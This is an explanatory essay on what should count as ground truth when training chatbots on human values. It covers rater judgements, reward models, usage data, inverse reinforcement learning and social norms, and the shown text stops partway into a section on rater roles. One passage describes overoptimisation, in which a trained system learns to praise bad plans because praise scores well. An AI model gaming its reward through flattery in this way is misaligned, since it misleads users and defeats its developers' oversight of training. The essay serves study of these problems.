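# Sources of ground truth for learning human values: raters, reward models and usage data

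## What ground truth means when the thing to be learned is a value

In machine learning, ground truth is the standard developers use to judge whether a model's answers are right. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, developers collect photographs that people have already labelled, train the program on some of them and test it on the rest. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude want their systems to learn human values, roughly what people care about and believe is right, which are harder to label. A chatbot has to learn from some source how to give advice, when to decline requests and how to balance tact with candour. The possible sources are what people do, what paid raters judge, what a model trained on those judgements predicts, what users do and say when they use a deployed system, and what people have written. Researchers disagree about which of these should count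 as ground truth, and some think none should.

### Checking a label by another route

The phrase "ground truth" comes from remote sensing. According to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), people in that field have used it since the 1960s for what someone measures directly at ground level, rather than what they infer from data gathered at a distance. If an analyst thinks a field in a satellite image holds wheat, the ground truth is what someone finds by walking out to the field and looking.

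Medicine has the same arrangement. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on finding breast cancer in mammograms, describes labeling the images either by a radiologist's grade or by pathology, the examination of tissue. The grade is more subjective, and a model that learns from grades may flag a breast that looks suspicious to radiologists but has no cancer. So researchers who want to know whether a model is right use evidence from outside the image. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study, counted a case as positive if tissue under the microscope confirmed cancer, and as negative if the woman stayed free of cancer until her next screening or for 24 months.

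The check is rarely perfect. *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of endometriosis, a gynaecological disease that doctors have traditionally confirmed by surgery. Surgeons miss some lesions, biopsies can be too small to read, and surgeons mostly operate on women who very probably have the disease, so the data include few healthy women. Högberg and her co-authors go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. One of their examples is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, and the dataset no longer shows which those were. That is a fair warning about labels, but a chemist could still test the mushrooms.

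Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a plan for a café, and the plan's profit forecast ignores the fact that the rent doubles after the first year. Answer A praises the plan, and Answer B points out the flaw. Part of this has an ordinary ground truth, since anyone can read the lease and, two years later, see whether the café is still open. But if the café went bankrupt, that would show only whether the forecast was sound, not how much candour should weigh against encouragement, how hard an adviser should press on someone else's decision, or whether a person who would rather try and fail than keep the money got bad advice at all. To find out about those things, a developer has to ask people or watch them, which produces another record of the kind that needed checking in the first place.

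In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert points out that most such training has a correct answer, such as a solved equation or a program that passes its tests, and that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimisation methods back to control engineering, where success has a definite meaning, such as using the least energy. That definite meaning was lost when the methods were applied to language.

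### Target and proxy, validity and reliability

The *target* is what developers want a system to learn, in this case human values. A *proxy* is something they can measure and use in its place. A measure is *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures, and *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring this vocabulary from the social sciences into computing, and they begin with something easy, a person's height. Measure it many times with a ruler, and each measurement is the true height plus an error:

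*m*ₙ = *h* + *e*ₙ

If the measurement errors scatter evenly around zero, the average approaches the true height *h*. An unsteady hand makes each ruler measurement less reliable, but averaging more of them reduces the error. Heights from dating profiles, however, are biased because people round up. If the typical exaggeration is *b*, the average approaches *h* + *b*, and adding profiles makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as one of validity. Hiring more raters likewise reduces the noise in the average rating, but not any bias the raters share.

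Unlike height, many things that institutions want to measure can't be observed directly, so they have to rely on proxies. In another of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, some American health-care programmes identify the patients who most need extra care by predicting which will cost the most. But costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, so two equally sick patients can have very different costs.

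*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) considers how psychologists can judge a proxy for something they can't observe directly when they have no criterion they fully trust. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure have a trait called compulsive rigidity, and checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist turns out to have rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots seems as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl advise treating the test and the rating as imperfect signs and asking whether the whole pattern of agreements and disagreements fits a theory of the trait.

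The thermometer offers a hopeful precedent. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to accept the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it showed regularities that touch had blurred, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of heat also explained why it worked, and people relied on touch, the original standard, much less. Something similar might happen with values, but so far there seems to be no counterpart to the melting points, a regularity outside people's own responses that a better measure would show more clearly.

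*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) lists, among the current uses of "ground truth", whatever the labellers happen to label. This definition avoids the question of whether ratings are valid, because a rating cannot be wrong if there is no separate value it is supposed to match.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives a more careful account of when a rating can be wrong. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a chatbot on ratings.) He says it depends on the raters' role. If raters are extending the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, the designers' labels are the ground truth, and the designers may overrule any rater. If raters are giving evidence, either of some fact or of what their community thinks, both they and the designers can be mistaken. If a representative group of raters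 has the authority to settle the matter, their verdict sets the standard. A developer who wants ratings to match the designers' views can check by asking the designers, but there is no such easy check for the values of people at large.

### Five records and how people produce them

Choices and practices come from people going about their lives. Somebody saves, spends, keeps a promise or scolds a friend who broke one, and an observer or a log records it. A researcher then infers a *revealed preference*, meaning a preference inferred from a person's choices, or a norm that a group follows and enforces. Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning technique for the first inference, works backwards from behaviour to a set of rewards that would explain it. Lambert and colleagues remark that the literature on RLHF seldom mentions this technique.

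To collect ratings, a developer hires raters, often through a contractor, and gives them written instructions. The raters see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the best one. The design of the rating form affects what they can express. According to Lambert, raters in early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not rate two answers as equal.

Developers train a *reward model* on ratings to predict, as a number, how raters would judge any answer, including answers no rater has seen. Because the model learns from the ratings, its agreement with them is not independent evidence that they are valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn of the same problem with scores that predict reoffending from arrest records, because such scores will agree well with other scores based on arrests.

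Usage data come from people who want something from the system. Some are *explicit feedback*, such as a thumbs-up. The rest are *implicit feedback*, which developers infer from behaviour, such as a user rephrasing a question. Developers' access to these data depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that the company may train on chats and coding sessions when users press the feedback buttons or otherwise allow it.

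Finally, text comes from people who were mostly writing for other people. Developers collect and filter it. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The summary also lists synthetic data, so the training content no longer comes only from people.

For the savings question, the five would register quite different things.

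| Record | What it would register |
|---|---|
| Choices and practices | Whether the user puts the savings in, and whether friends and advisers who see such plans speak up or keep quiet. |
| Ratings | Which answer a rater with no money at stake marks as better. |
| Reward-model scores | One number for A and one for B, each a forecast of the raters' verdict on a plan that none of them may have read. |
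| Usage data | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether the user argues, asks again, leaves or comes back. |
| Text | How often, and in what words, people have praised or picked apart plans like this one in writing. |

### How training uses them

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a collection of human writing. It can then produce both A and B, since people have written plenty of both. Raters next compare answers that the model generates. If several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority vote, and trains a reward model on the result, using a formula that turns comparisons into scores. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the language model is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and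 the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable, so if A outscores B, the policy shifts towards praise.

Among the variants Coyne notes, direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, while other methods use a language model as the rater, sometimes by having it apply written principles. Anthropic has such a document, called Claude's constitution, and according to its *Transparency Hub*, the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 after pretraining aimed to make the model behave in line with the values set out there. Once a system is public, developers can also use data from its use in the next round of training.

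### Four ways a record and a value come apart

Leaving random noise aside, a record can diverge from people's values in four ways, and it matters which, because the repairs differ.

A rating may measure something other than the rater's values. A rater may pick A because it is warmer or better laid out, and a user may give a thumbs-up out of relief at good news. The rater may also have no opinion to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research into *non-attitudes*, answers from people who hold no opinion on the question, and argues that developers should establish what ratings measure before they refine ways of combining them. A rater with no view on candour versus encouragement still has to choose a response. The remedy is to ask a better question or let raters decline to answer.

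A source of ground truth may sample the wrong people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Its researchers warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum" of people the models would affect (quoted in Högberg and colleagues). Users who press feedback buttons and people who write a great deal online are also unrepresentative. A wider pool helps if the developer has decided whom it should represent. If the raters' job is only to extend the designers' views, resembling the designers is not a fault.

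The people may have lacked information. A rater with two minutes to read the café plan might miss the clause about the rent and honestly prefer A. Neither the question nor the choice of rater would be at fault, and asking a thousand others with two minutes each would not help. Conduct can mislead in the same way. A user who invests without knowing about the rent reveals a preference for the profitable café they thought they were buying. More time or an expert's notes might change the verdict, though it is hard to say how much a person must know before their judgement is the one to learn from.

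The record may also change once a system is trained on it, whereas a tissue sample stays the same however many models learn from it. Suppose a reward model learned from comparisons in which praise mostly went to plans that deserved it, so that praise was a passable sign of a good answer. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so the system learns to praise bad plans too. Its score keeps rising while its advice gets worse, which is called *overoptimisation*. Users who hear every day that their ideas are excellent may also come to expect it and mark down an answer like B, and text that models write can end up in the next model's pretraining data. Evidence that a proxy was valid before training is therefore weak evidence that it is still valid afterwards, and a developer who wants to know has to check again, if possible against a record that the training did not affect.

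## The case for people's choices and practices

People do most things unobserved by AI systems. When they take jobs, repay loans or scold queue-jumpers, they leave a record of what matters to them that AI training has not influenced. Among researchers who want AI systems to learn values from this record, many economists and computer scientists look for each person's preferences, which they write down as numbers. Others look for the norms that a group shares and enforces.

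### Why conduct might count for more than answers

The user who puts their savings into a café loses the money if the café fails. A rater who marks the encouraging answer as better loses nothing, whatever happens. People have reason to take more care over a choice they must live with, and less reason to choose what merely sounds good. A friend who warns the user off the plan also takes a risk, since the user may resent it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suggest that disapproval is especially credible when voicing it damages the critic's own relationships, because few people would pay that price for a norm they didn't hold. (They add that social media has made some disapproval very cheap, since it takes one press of a share button.)

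Conduct also covers things people can do but can't explain. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone during a conversation. When asked for the right distance, some people name different figures and others show it with their hands, but they can tell when someone gets it wrong. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as a similar case, where it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another, although a good driver can demonstrate it.

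Finally, nobody has to ask a question to get this evidence, so people aren't prompted to invent an opinion. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that if shoes are in a neat row by the front door, someone must have put them that way. A robot could infer on its first day that someone in the house wanted them like that.

### From purchases to reward functions

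The economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained what people bought by supposing that they maximised utility, a number for how much a person wants each thing, but nobody could measure utility with any certainty. Samuelson started from the purchases. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed that she prefers tea. This works only if she is consistent and doesn't buy the coffee on another day when she could have had the tea. If her purchases are consistent enough, an economist can write down a utility function that she acts as if she were maximising. Only the order of the numbers matters, so giving tea 2 and coffee 1 describes her shopping as well as giving them 200 and 1.

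*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the same task for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, to search for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible and searches for a reward function that would make it so. For example, a driver who brakes before a blind bend gains nothing at that moment, but the braking makes sense if a crash has a very low reward.

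A system that has learned what a driver is trying to reach and avoid can plan a new route on roads the driver never took, where a system trained only to copy the driver's turns may fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when a system has to work in new environments or do better than the people it learned from.

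Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which fits because it makes every way of acting equally good. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they therefore also required the reward function to separate the observed behaviour as clearly as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose among the reward functions that fit, but it adds no information about the driver.

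*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later proposed a version of this as a definition of the whole problem of aligning a machine with human values. In its model, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. The robot therefore has to learn a fact about the human, and the human's actions are evidence about it.

### Choices with noise in them

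Nobody always makes the best choice. The usual amendment is to suppose that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake:

P(*a*) = exp(*b* × *v*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*b* × *v*(*a*′))

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, *v*(*a*) is how much they value it, and the sum runs over all the options. *b* measures how reliably they choose what they value more. At *b* = 0 they choose at random, and the larger *b* is, the closer they come to always choosing the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula follows if the observer assumes only that the person gets, on average, within a certain distance of the best option. The further the person falls short, the lower *b* is.

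Suppose someone spends a hundred free evenings with a phone and a half-read novel at hand. On 88 of them they scroll on the phone (option X), and on 12 they read (option Y). With two options, the formula gives the odds of X against Y as exp(*b* × (*v*(X) − *v*(Y))). The observed odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, so *b* times the gap in value is the natural logarithm of 7.3, or about 2.

The slips help the observer here. If the person had picked up the phone every evening, the observer would know that they ranked it first but not by how much, as with the tea and coffee. The 12 evenings with the novel give some information about the size of the gap. But the observer learns only the product of *b* and the gap, which is 2, and many pairs of numbers have that product.

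| Assumed *b* | Value of phone minus value of novel | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Prefers the phone and usually acts on it. |
| 0.5 | 4 | Prefers the phone by twice as much, but chooses more carelessly. |
| −1 | −2 | Prefers the novel, and usually ends up on the phone anyway. |

If a system serves only this person, the difference between 2 and 4 does little harm, since the phone ranks first either way. The difference matters more when the system has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Two housemates might each scroll on 88 evenings out of 100 even if one of them cares twice as much about scrolling as the other.

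A negative *b* is more serious because it reverses the order. It describes someone who regularly picks what they value less, as many people would say they do in the evenings.

A learning system that uses this formula starts by assigning probabilities to different values the person might have. After each choice, it raises the probability of the values that made that choice more likely. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the phone is ahead by 2 and that the novel is ahead by 2, and its designer has set *b* to 1. After one evening of scrolling, it assigns an 88% probability to the person preferring the phone, and after a second evening, 98%. If the designer had set *b* to −1, the same two evenings would have led it to assign a 98% probability to the person preferring the novel.

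### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, the system can't learn *b* along with everything else by watching for longer. They replace the single number *b* with what they call a planner, which is any rule that turns what a person wants into what the person does, with habits, biases and blunders included. An explanation of someone's behaviour then consists of a planner and a reward function, and it fits if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

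Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. This planner fits whether the person loves novels, hates them or wants nothing at all. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. Using a result by Everitt and others, they also show that whatever a machine does when it has to act on a guess, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the machine's result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

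A scientist would reply that absurd explanations always fit and that we should prefer the simplest. This is Occam's razor, and it usually works. To test it here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it out. Three explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and this is just how they behave.
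- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person hates everything they do, and always does what they hate most.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a bare description. Each of these three explanations adds only a line or two to that description. A sensible friend's explanation, that the person would like to read more but finds the phone hard to resist, has to include much more, such as how strong the pull is and which evenings were lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to include how large it is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

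If we put a minus sign in front of everything the person values, and another in front of the planner so that it aims for the worst outcome instead of the best, the two cancel and the behaviour is exactly the same. This explanation is only two symbols longer than the friend's, and the last row of the table is an example of it.

It is beyond dispute that any reward function fits any behaviour, but the claims about simplicity are less secure. They hold only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define, and the claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite, so a system that relies on it would not learn much about what they want.

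Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive how things ought to be solely from how they are. An observer also needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These cannot be learned from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree on who is being irrational.

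The theorem applies to asking people as well as watching them, because an answer is also behaviour. An observer still has to interpret what someone means by clicking on Answer A or telling a friend that they wish they read more. A rater who always marked the answer they thought worse would leave the same clicks as a rater with the opposite opinions. So the case for asking people rather than watching them has to be that a positive *b* is a safer assumption for answers than for evenings spent with a phone. That is often plausible, but it is one of the assumptions we need under the theorem, and we can't confirm it from the answers alone.

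### Building in the ways people go wrong

One response is to write the assumptions down. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes they could quit and regrets each cigarette. A noisy-choice model with a positive *b* might predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value. The slips all go in the same direction, so more days of data only make the model's estimate more precise without correcting it.

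Evans and colleagues therefore model two failings: people may have false beliefs, and they may give too much weight to whatever is available soon. In the simplest version of the second, a person divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. $100 today is then worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so they take the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so they plan to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

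The researchers then drew maps with two doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop, and she gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, and takes a longer route to avoid the smell of doughnuts. Given a route, their program computes how probable each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and carelessness is.

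In one test, a character went out three times, ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. The program estimated a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, because the character had taken a detour to get there, which makes little sense for someone who wanted a doughnut. Counting meals alone would have suggested a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% also thought the character preferred the café.

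That is close to an even split, so it's weak support for either reading. A deeper problem is that the test used onlookers' opinions as its standard. The researchers had no separate record of what a real Alice wanted, and they list finding a better standard among their priorities for future work. A method meant to learn values from conduct therefore relies on people's judgements about which parts of other people's conduct were mistakes. Onlookers also don't always see temptation. When people did not know whether Alice had the facts right, they more often guessed that she hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she preferred the one she went to.

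*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more encouraging result for a narrower problem, yes-or-no decisions that people make without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor must decide from a scan whether to order a biopsy. If she orders one whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%, she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Clear scans would never reveal this, because doctors with very different priorities would all make the same decisions. The paper shows that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, even when the person decides imperfectly. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows for any planner, because the paper assumes that the person is trading off two kinds of mistake. Conduct can reveal much more about preferences when we can make an assumption like this about the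 person.

### Reading other kinds of input as choices

Jeon and colleagues extend the noisy-choice formula to almost anything a person does around a robot. They ask what options the person had and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Someone who hits the off switch could have left it alone, so they must have preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. If someone says "Do not go into the water", a robot that never moves would be obeying, but a person who wanted that could have told it to stay put. People tend to praise or scold a robot according to what they expected of it, so a scolding means that the robot did worse than expected, not necessarily that it did badly. A rater's comparison is the simplest case, because both options are on the screen.

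On this view, ratings and everyday conduct are both choices, each kind with its own *b*, and a system can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. The mirror image remains, since reversing the sign of every *b* and every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the developer has to assume less. If the developer assumes a positive *b* for just one kind of input, the system can infer the signs of the others from whether they agree with it. Suppose the developer trusts what our reader says the next morning about their evenings, and the reader says they wish they had read the novel. The system can then conclude that the evening choices have a negative *b*. But this only works because the developer already decided to trust the morning over the evening, and we wanted to find out which record to trust.

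Inferring people's values from their choices also requires knowing what their options were. Someone who stays in a miserable job may love it, or may have had no other offer. An observer who wrongly assumes they had better offers will conclude that they prefer the job. Jeon and colleagues warn about such mistakes. They add that a robot with a wrong model of people could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand, and that nobody has settled how to combine different people's preferences fairly.

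### Norms instead of individual utility

So far the target has been something inside one person, which seems too narrow for the café plan. How frank an adviser should be depends partly on what this user wants and partly on what people in general expect of advisers.

A person may not have a consistent utility function. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone choosing a holiday who prefers the beach to the mountains for their health, the mountains to a cultural tour for adventure, and the tour to the beach for intellectual interest. No utility function can represent these preferences, because each option would have to score higher than itself. They don't find this mysterious, since different pairs of options bring out different sides of a person.

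They propose a target that belongs to the group and build it from a few definitions. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done it before, such as saying "hello" when they answer the phone. If everyone else switched to another word, you would have a reason to switch too. A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, from a nervous laugh to dismissal from a job. A *norm* exists where sanctions encourage some behaviour and the pattern of sanctions is itself a convention that holds among strangers across much of a society.

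Under these definitions, what most people do is not automatically the norm. Leibo and colleagues describe a road where the legal limit is 65 miles per hour but drivers expect one another to do 75, and may honk at somebody who keeps to 65. Measuring speeds would show only how fast people drive, while the honking is evidence of how fast they think others ought to drive. A system that learns norms therefore has to observe how people respond to each other's conduct, including what they say about it afterwards, because people learn many norms from gossip about others' offences.

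One of the studies they cite suggests how specific these responses can be. Mathew and Boyd told Turkana herders in Kenya stories about a warrior who had let others down on a cattle raid. The herders were more likely to support punishing him if he had run away than if he was merely unskilled. The punishments were criticising him, refusing to lend him an animal and keeping their daughters from marrying him. The herders seem to have wanted to punish cowardice, not just failure. But the warriors were imaginary, so the answers are evidence of what people say they would punish.

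Leibo and colleagues doubt that humanity has a hidden objective that everyone would agree on if misunderstandings were cleared away. In their view, societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have norms and institutions for handling it. So they would have an AI system learn what is appropriate to a particular role and community, for example that a comedy-writing assistant may swear but a customer-service agent shouldn't.

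For the café plan, a system could learn how friends, accountants and bank clerks respond to a doubtful scheme, and how others then treat them. People may blame a friend who kept quiet about the rent, but complain about a clerk who volunteered an opinion on their plan. A chatbot's role differs from all of these. Conduct from before chatbots existed has the advantage that no chatbot influenced it, but for the same reason it contains no settled practice for how a chatbot should behave. Logs of people using chatbots may help fill that gap, though they have their own problems.

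The theorem also applies to learning norms, though a system may need to assume less. It still has to know which acts express disapproval, and if it mistook scolding for praise, it would learn every norm backwards. Leibo and colleagues think people within one culture seldom disagree about which acts these are. People from different cultures can misread them. Leibo and colleagues describe an anthropologist named Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada and missed repeated warnings about showing her emotions in public, until her hosts had to make their disapproval much plainer. An assumption about what disapproval looks like is far smaller than a complete theory of human irrationality, and a developer could check it by asking a few local people.

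### Unjust practices, and the people who object to them

One objection is that people do terrible things, often together and with everyone's approval. Leibo and colleagues accept this. They cite slavery as a set of practices that people once considered appropriate, and they say that what is appropriate is not always what is good. They also give a more everyday example, the finding by Babcock and others that women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks, are asked more often by colleagues, and say yes more often when asked. Elsewhere, Leibo and colleagues list some of the same tasks, such as doing one's share of the administration, to show that norms make people cooperate. An AI office assistant that had learned this practice would ask a woman to take the minutes, and perhaps nobody would notice.

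Individual choices have the same weakness. People cheat, neglect their parents and spend money to spite their neighbours, and a method that infers what they want from what they do will count spite among their values along with kindness. We also can't rely on disapproval to filter out bad practices. Slave societies directed much of their disapproval, and much of their law, at people who helped others escape.

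Defenders of learning from practice can reply that the record of people's choices also includes the choices of those who opposed accepted practices. Abolitionists preached, petitioned and gave up sugar that enslaved people had grown, and some of these choices required sacrifice. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the political scientists March and Olsen, argue that demands for reform come from people's sense of what is appropriate at least as much as from calculating gains and losses. Legal systems even have rules for changing their own rules. A system that learned from all of human practice would therefore also learn how people criticise practices and sometimes end them.

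This is a good reply to the charge that conduct contains only the status quo, but it helps much less in deciding whom to follow. Leibo and colleagues note that when groups want different norms, the prevailing norm may shift with the groups' numbers and power. A system that followed the norm backed by the most sanctions would therefore have sided with the slaveholders until they began to lose. To side with the abolitionists earlier, it would have needed a reason to think their criticism was right, other than the number of people acting on it. Deferring to a society's procedures for settling disputes doesn't solve this, because legislatures protected slavery for a long time before they abolished it.

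Fear can also hide people's values. Leibo and colleagues describe populations in which many people dislike a norm but say nothing because they think the consequences of speaking out would be too severe. When they learn that speaking out has become safer, perhaps because fewer people are left to disapprove, the norm can collapse quickly. Until then, someone who complies unwillingly may leave the same record as someone who complies gladly. This complicates the earlier argument that choices are sincere because people give something up to make them, since here people comply to avoid the consequences of being sincere. To find out whether a person complies willingly, someone has to ask them in private, where they can answer honestly without fear.

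## The case for raters' judgements

The case for learning values from raters' judgements of a chatbot's answers is that asking people can reveal things that observing them can't, such as whether they follow a norm willingly. A researcher who has to ask about that can also ask them about the AI system itself.

### What a developer can find out by asking

Data on people's behaviour covers only situations they have already faced, which is a serious limit when the system is new. A developer who worries about how a chatbot would advise someone with a doubtful café plan can write that prompt, generate answers and have raters judge them the same day, without waiting for a real case. The developer also knows exactly which options the raters had, whereas someone observing everyday choices often has to guess.

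Raters don't need to explain how they know which answer is better. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers who thought ratings were particularly useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Most people could read two answers and pick the cruel one, even if few could write a rule for when frankness becomes cruelty.

Researchers used to avoid asking people for their judgements because it was slow and expensive. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 on training language systems to suit people's preferences, and few of those projects asked people directly. Some relied on proxies such as the sentiment of what users wrote or the length of their responses. These proxies are crude, since a long reply may come from a happy user or an angry one.

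A developer can tell raters what to judge, such as by asking them to ignore the layout or to consider how the user will feel in a year. This isn't possible with usage data, which records choices people have already made. Raters can also give reasons. If a rater marks an answer down and writes that it sounds cold, the developer learns that the problem was the tone and can try saying the same thing more kindly. Kirk and colleagues found projects that collected written comments like this, and others in which people edited the system's answer or wrote a better one.

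Finally, most of the pressures that make people act against their own values are absent when they judge an answer given to somebody else. A person who spends every evening on their phone can still say the next morning that an app designed to keep people scrolling is bad for them. The user with the café plan may have dreamed of it for years and long to hear that it is brilliant, but a rater has no stake in the answer, just as we prefer judges in court to have no stake in the case. The absence of these pressures is probably the best reason to assume that people's ratings follow their values more closely than their behaviour does. Rating has other pressures, though, such as boredom and the wish to please a client.

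### What OpenAI's raters do

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published on the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI now collects judgements. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of that user's earlier requests. The contractor then summarises what the user wants, and rates and criticises a set of replies from ChatGPT.

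Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian article about the report, describes how a contractor rates ChatGPT's replies. The contractor sums up the user's aim in one sentence, compares four replies, and notes at least three points on which they do or don't match the behaviour OpenAI expects. The contractor then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. Contractors should take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that lack sources.

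The contractors work from written guides. In one, OpenAI asks for replies that understand the user's intent, give accurate help and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors also look for sycophancy, patronising tones, too many emojis and claims to personal experience, such as ChatGPT writing as if it were a chef.

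Suppose one of these contractors is rating the answers to the café plan. The rating depends a lot on their one-sentence summary of the request. If they write that the user wants to know whether the plan is sound, B is clearly more helpful. If they write that the user has decided and wants encouragement, the case for A is stronger. But under the guides, they should still give A a low score, even if they would have enjoyed reading it themselves, because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter people less.

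Scores on a scale give a developer more information than a choice between two answers. A rater who scores four replies 1, 1, 2 and 2 has reported that all of them are bad. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects using comparisons gave raters no way to report this. They thought this was a particular problem for judging harm, because the less harmful of two dangerous answers would still count as preferred.

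Project Lily's contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so a contractor who overlooked the rent clause would not necessarily have done the job badly. OpenAI also filters the prompts to remove personal information. This protects users, some of whom ask ChatGPT to keep their conversations secret, but it may also remove something a good adviser would want to know. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports one contractor's complaint that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other.

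### How InstructGPT's designers chose their raters

OpenAI had used a similar method in 2022 to train InstructGPT. Its contractors wrote model answers to some prompts and, for others, ranked up to nine answers from the model. Ranking nine answers gives the developer 36 pairwise comparisons, because it places each answer above or below each of the other eight.

The researchers selected these contractors partly for agreeing with them, and tended to reject applicants whose verdicts matched their own less than 75% of the time. They also graded the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. The 75% cut-off is less strict than it sounds, because with two options to choose from, an applicant could reach it by knowing what the researchers would say in half the cases and guessing in the rest.

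Once the contractors had started, the researchers wrote instructions for them and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In a passage that Coyne quotes, the researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's preferences.

### Three roles for a rater

Other developers have wanted something different from their raters. Coyne's three roles for raters are extension, evidence and authority. Each role affects whom a developer should hire, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their answers.

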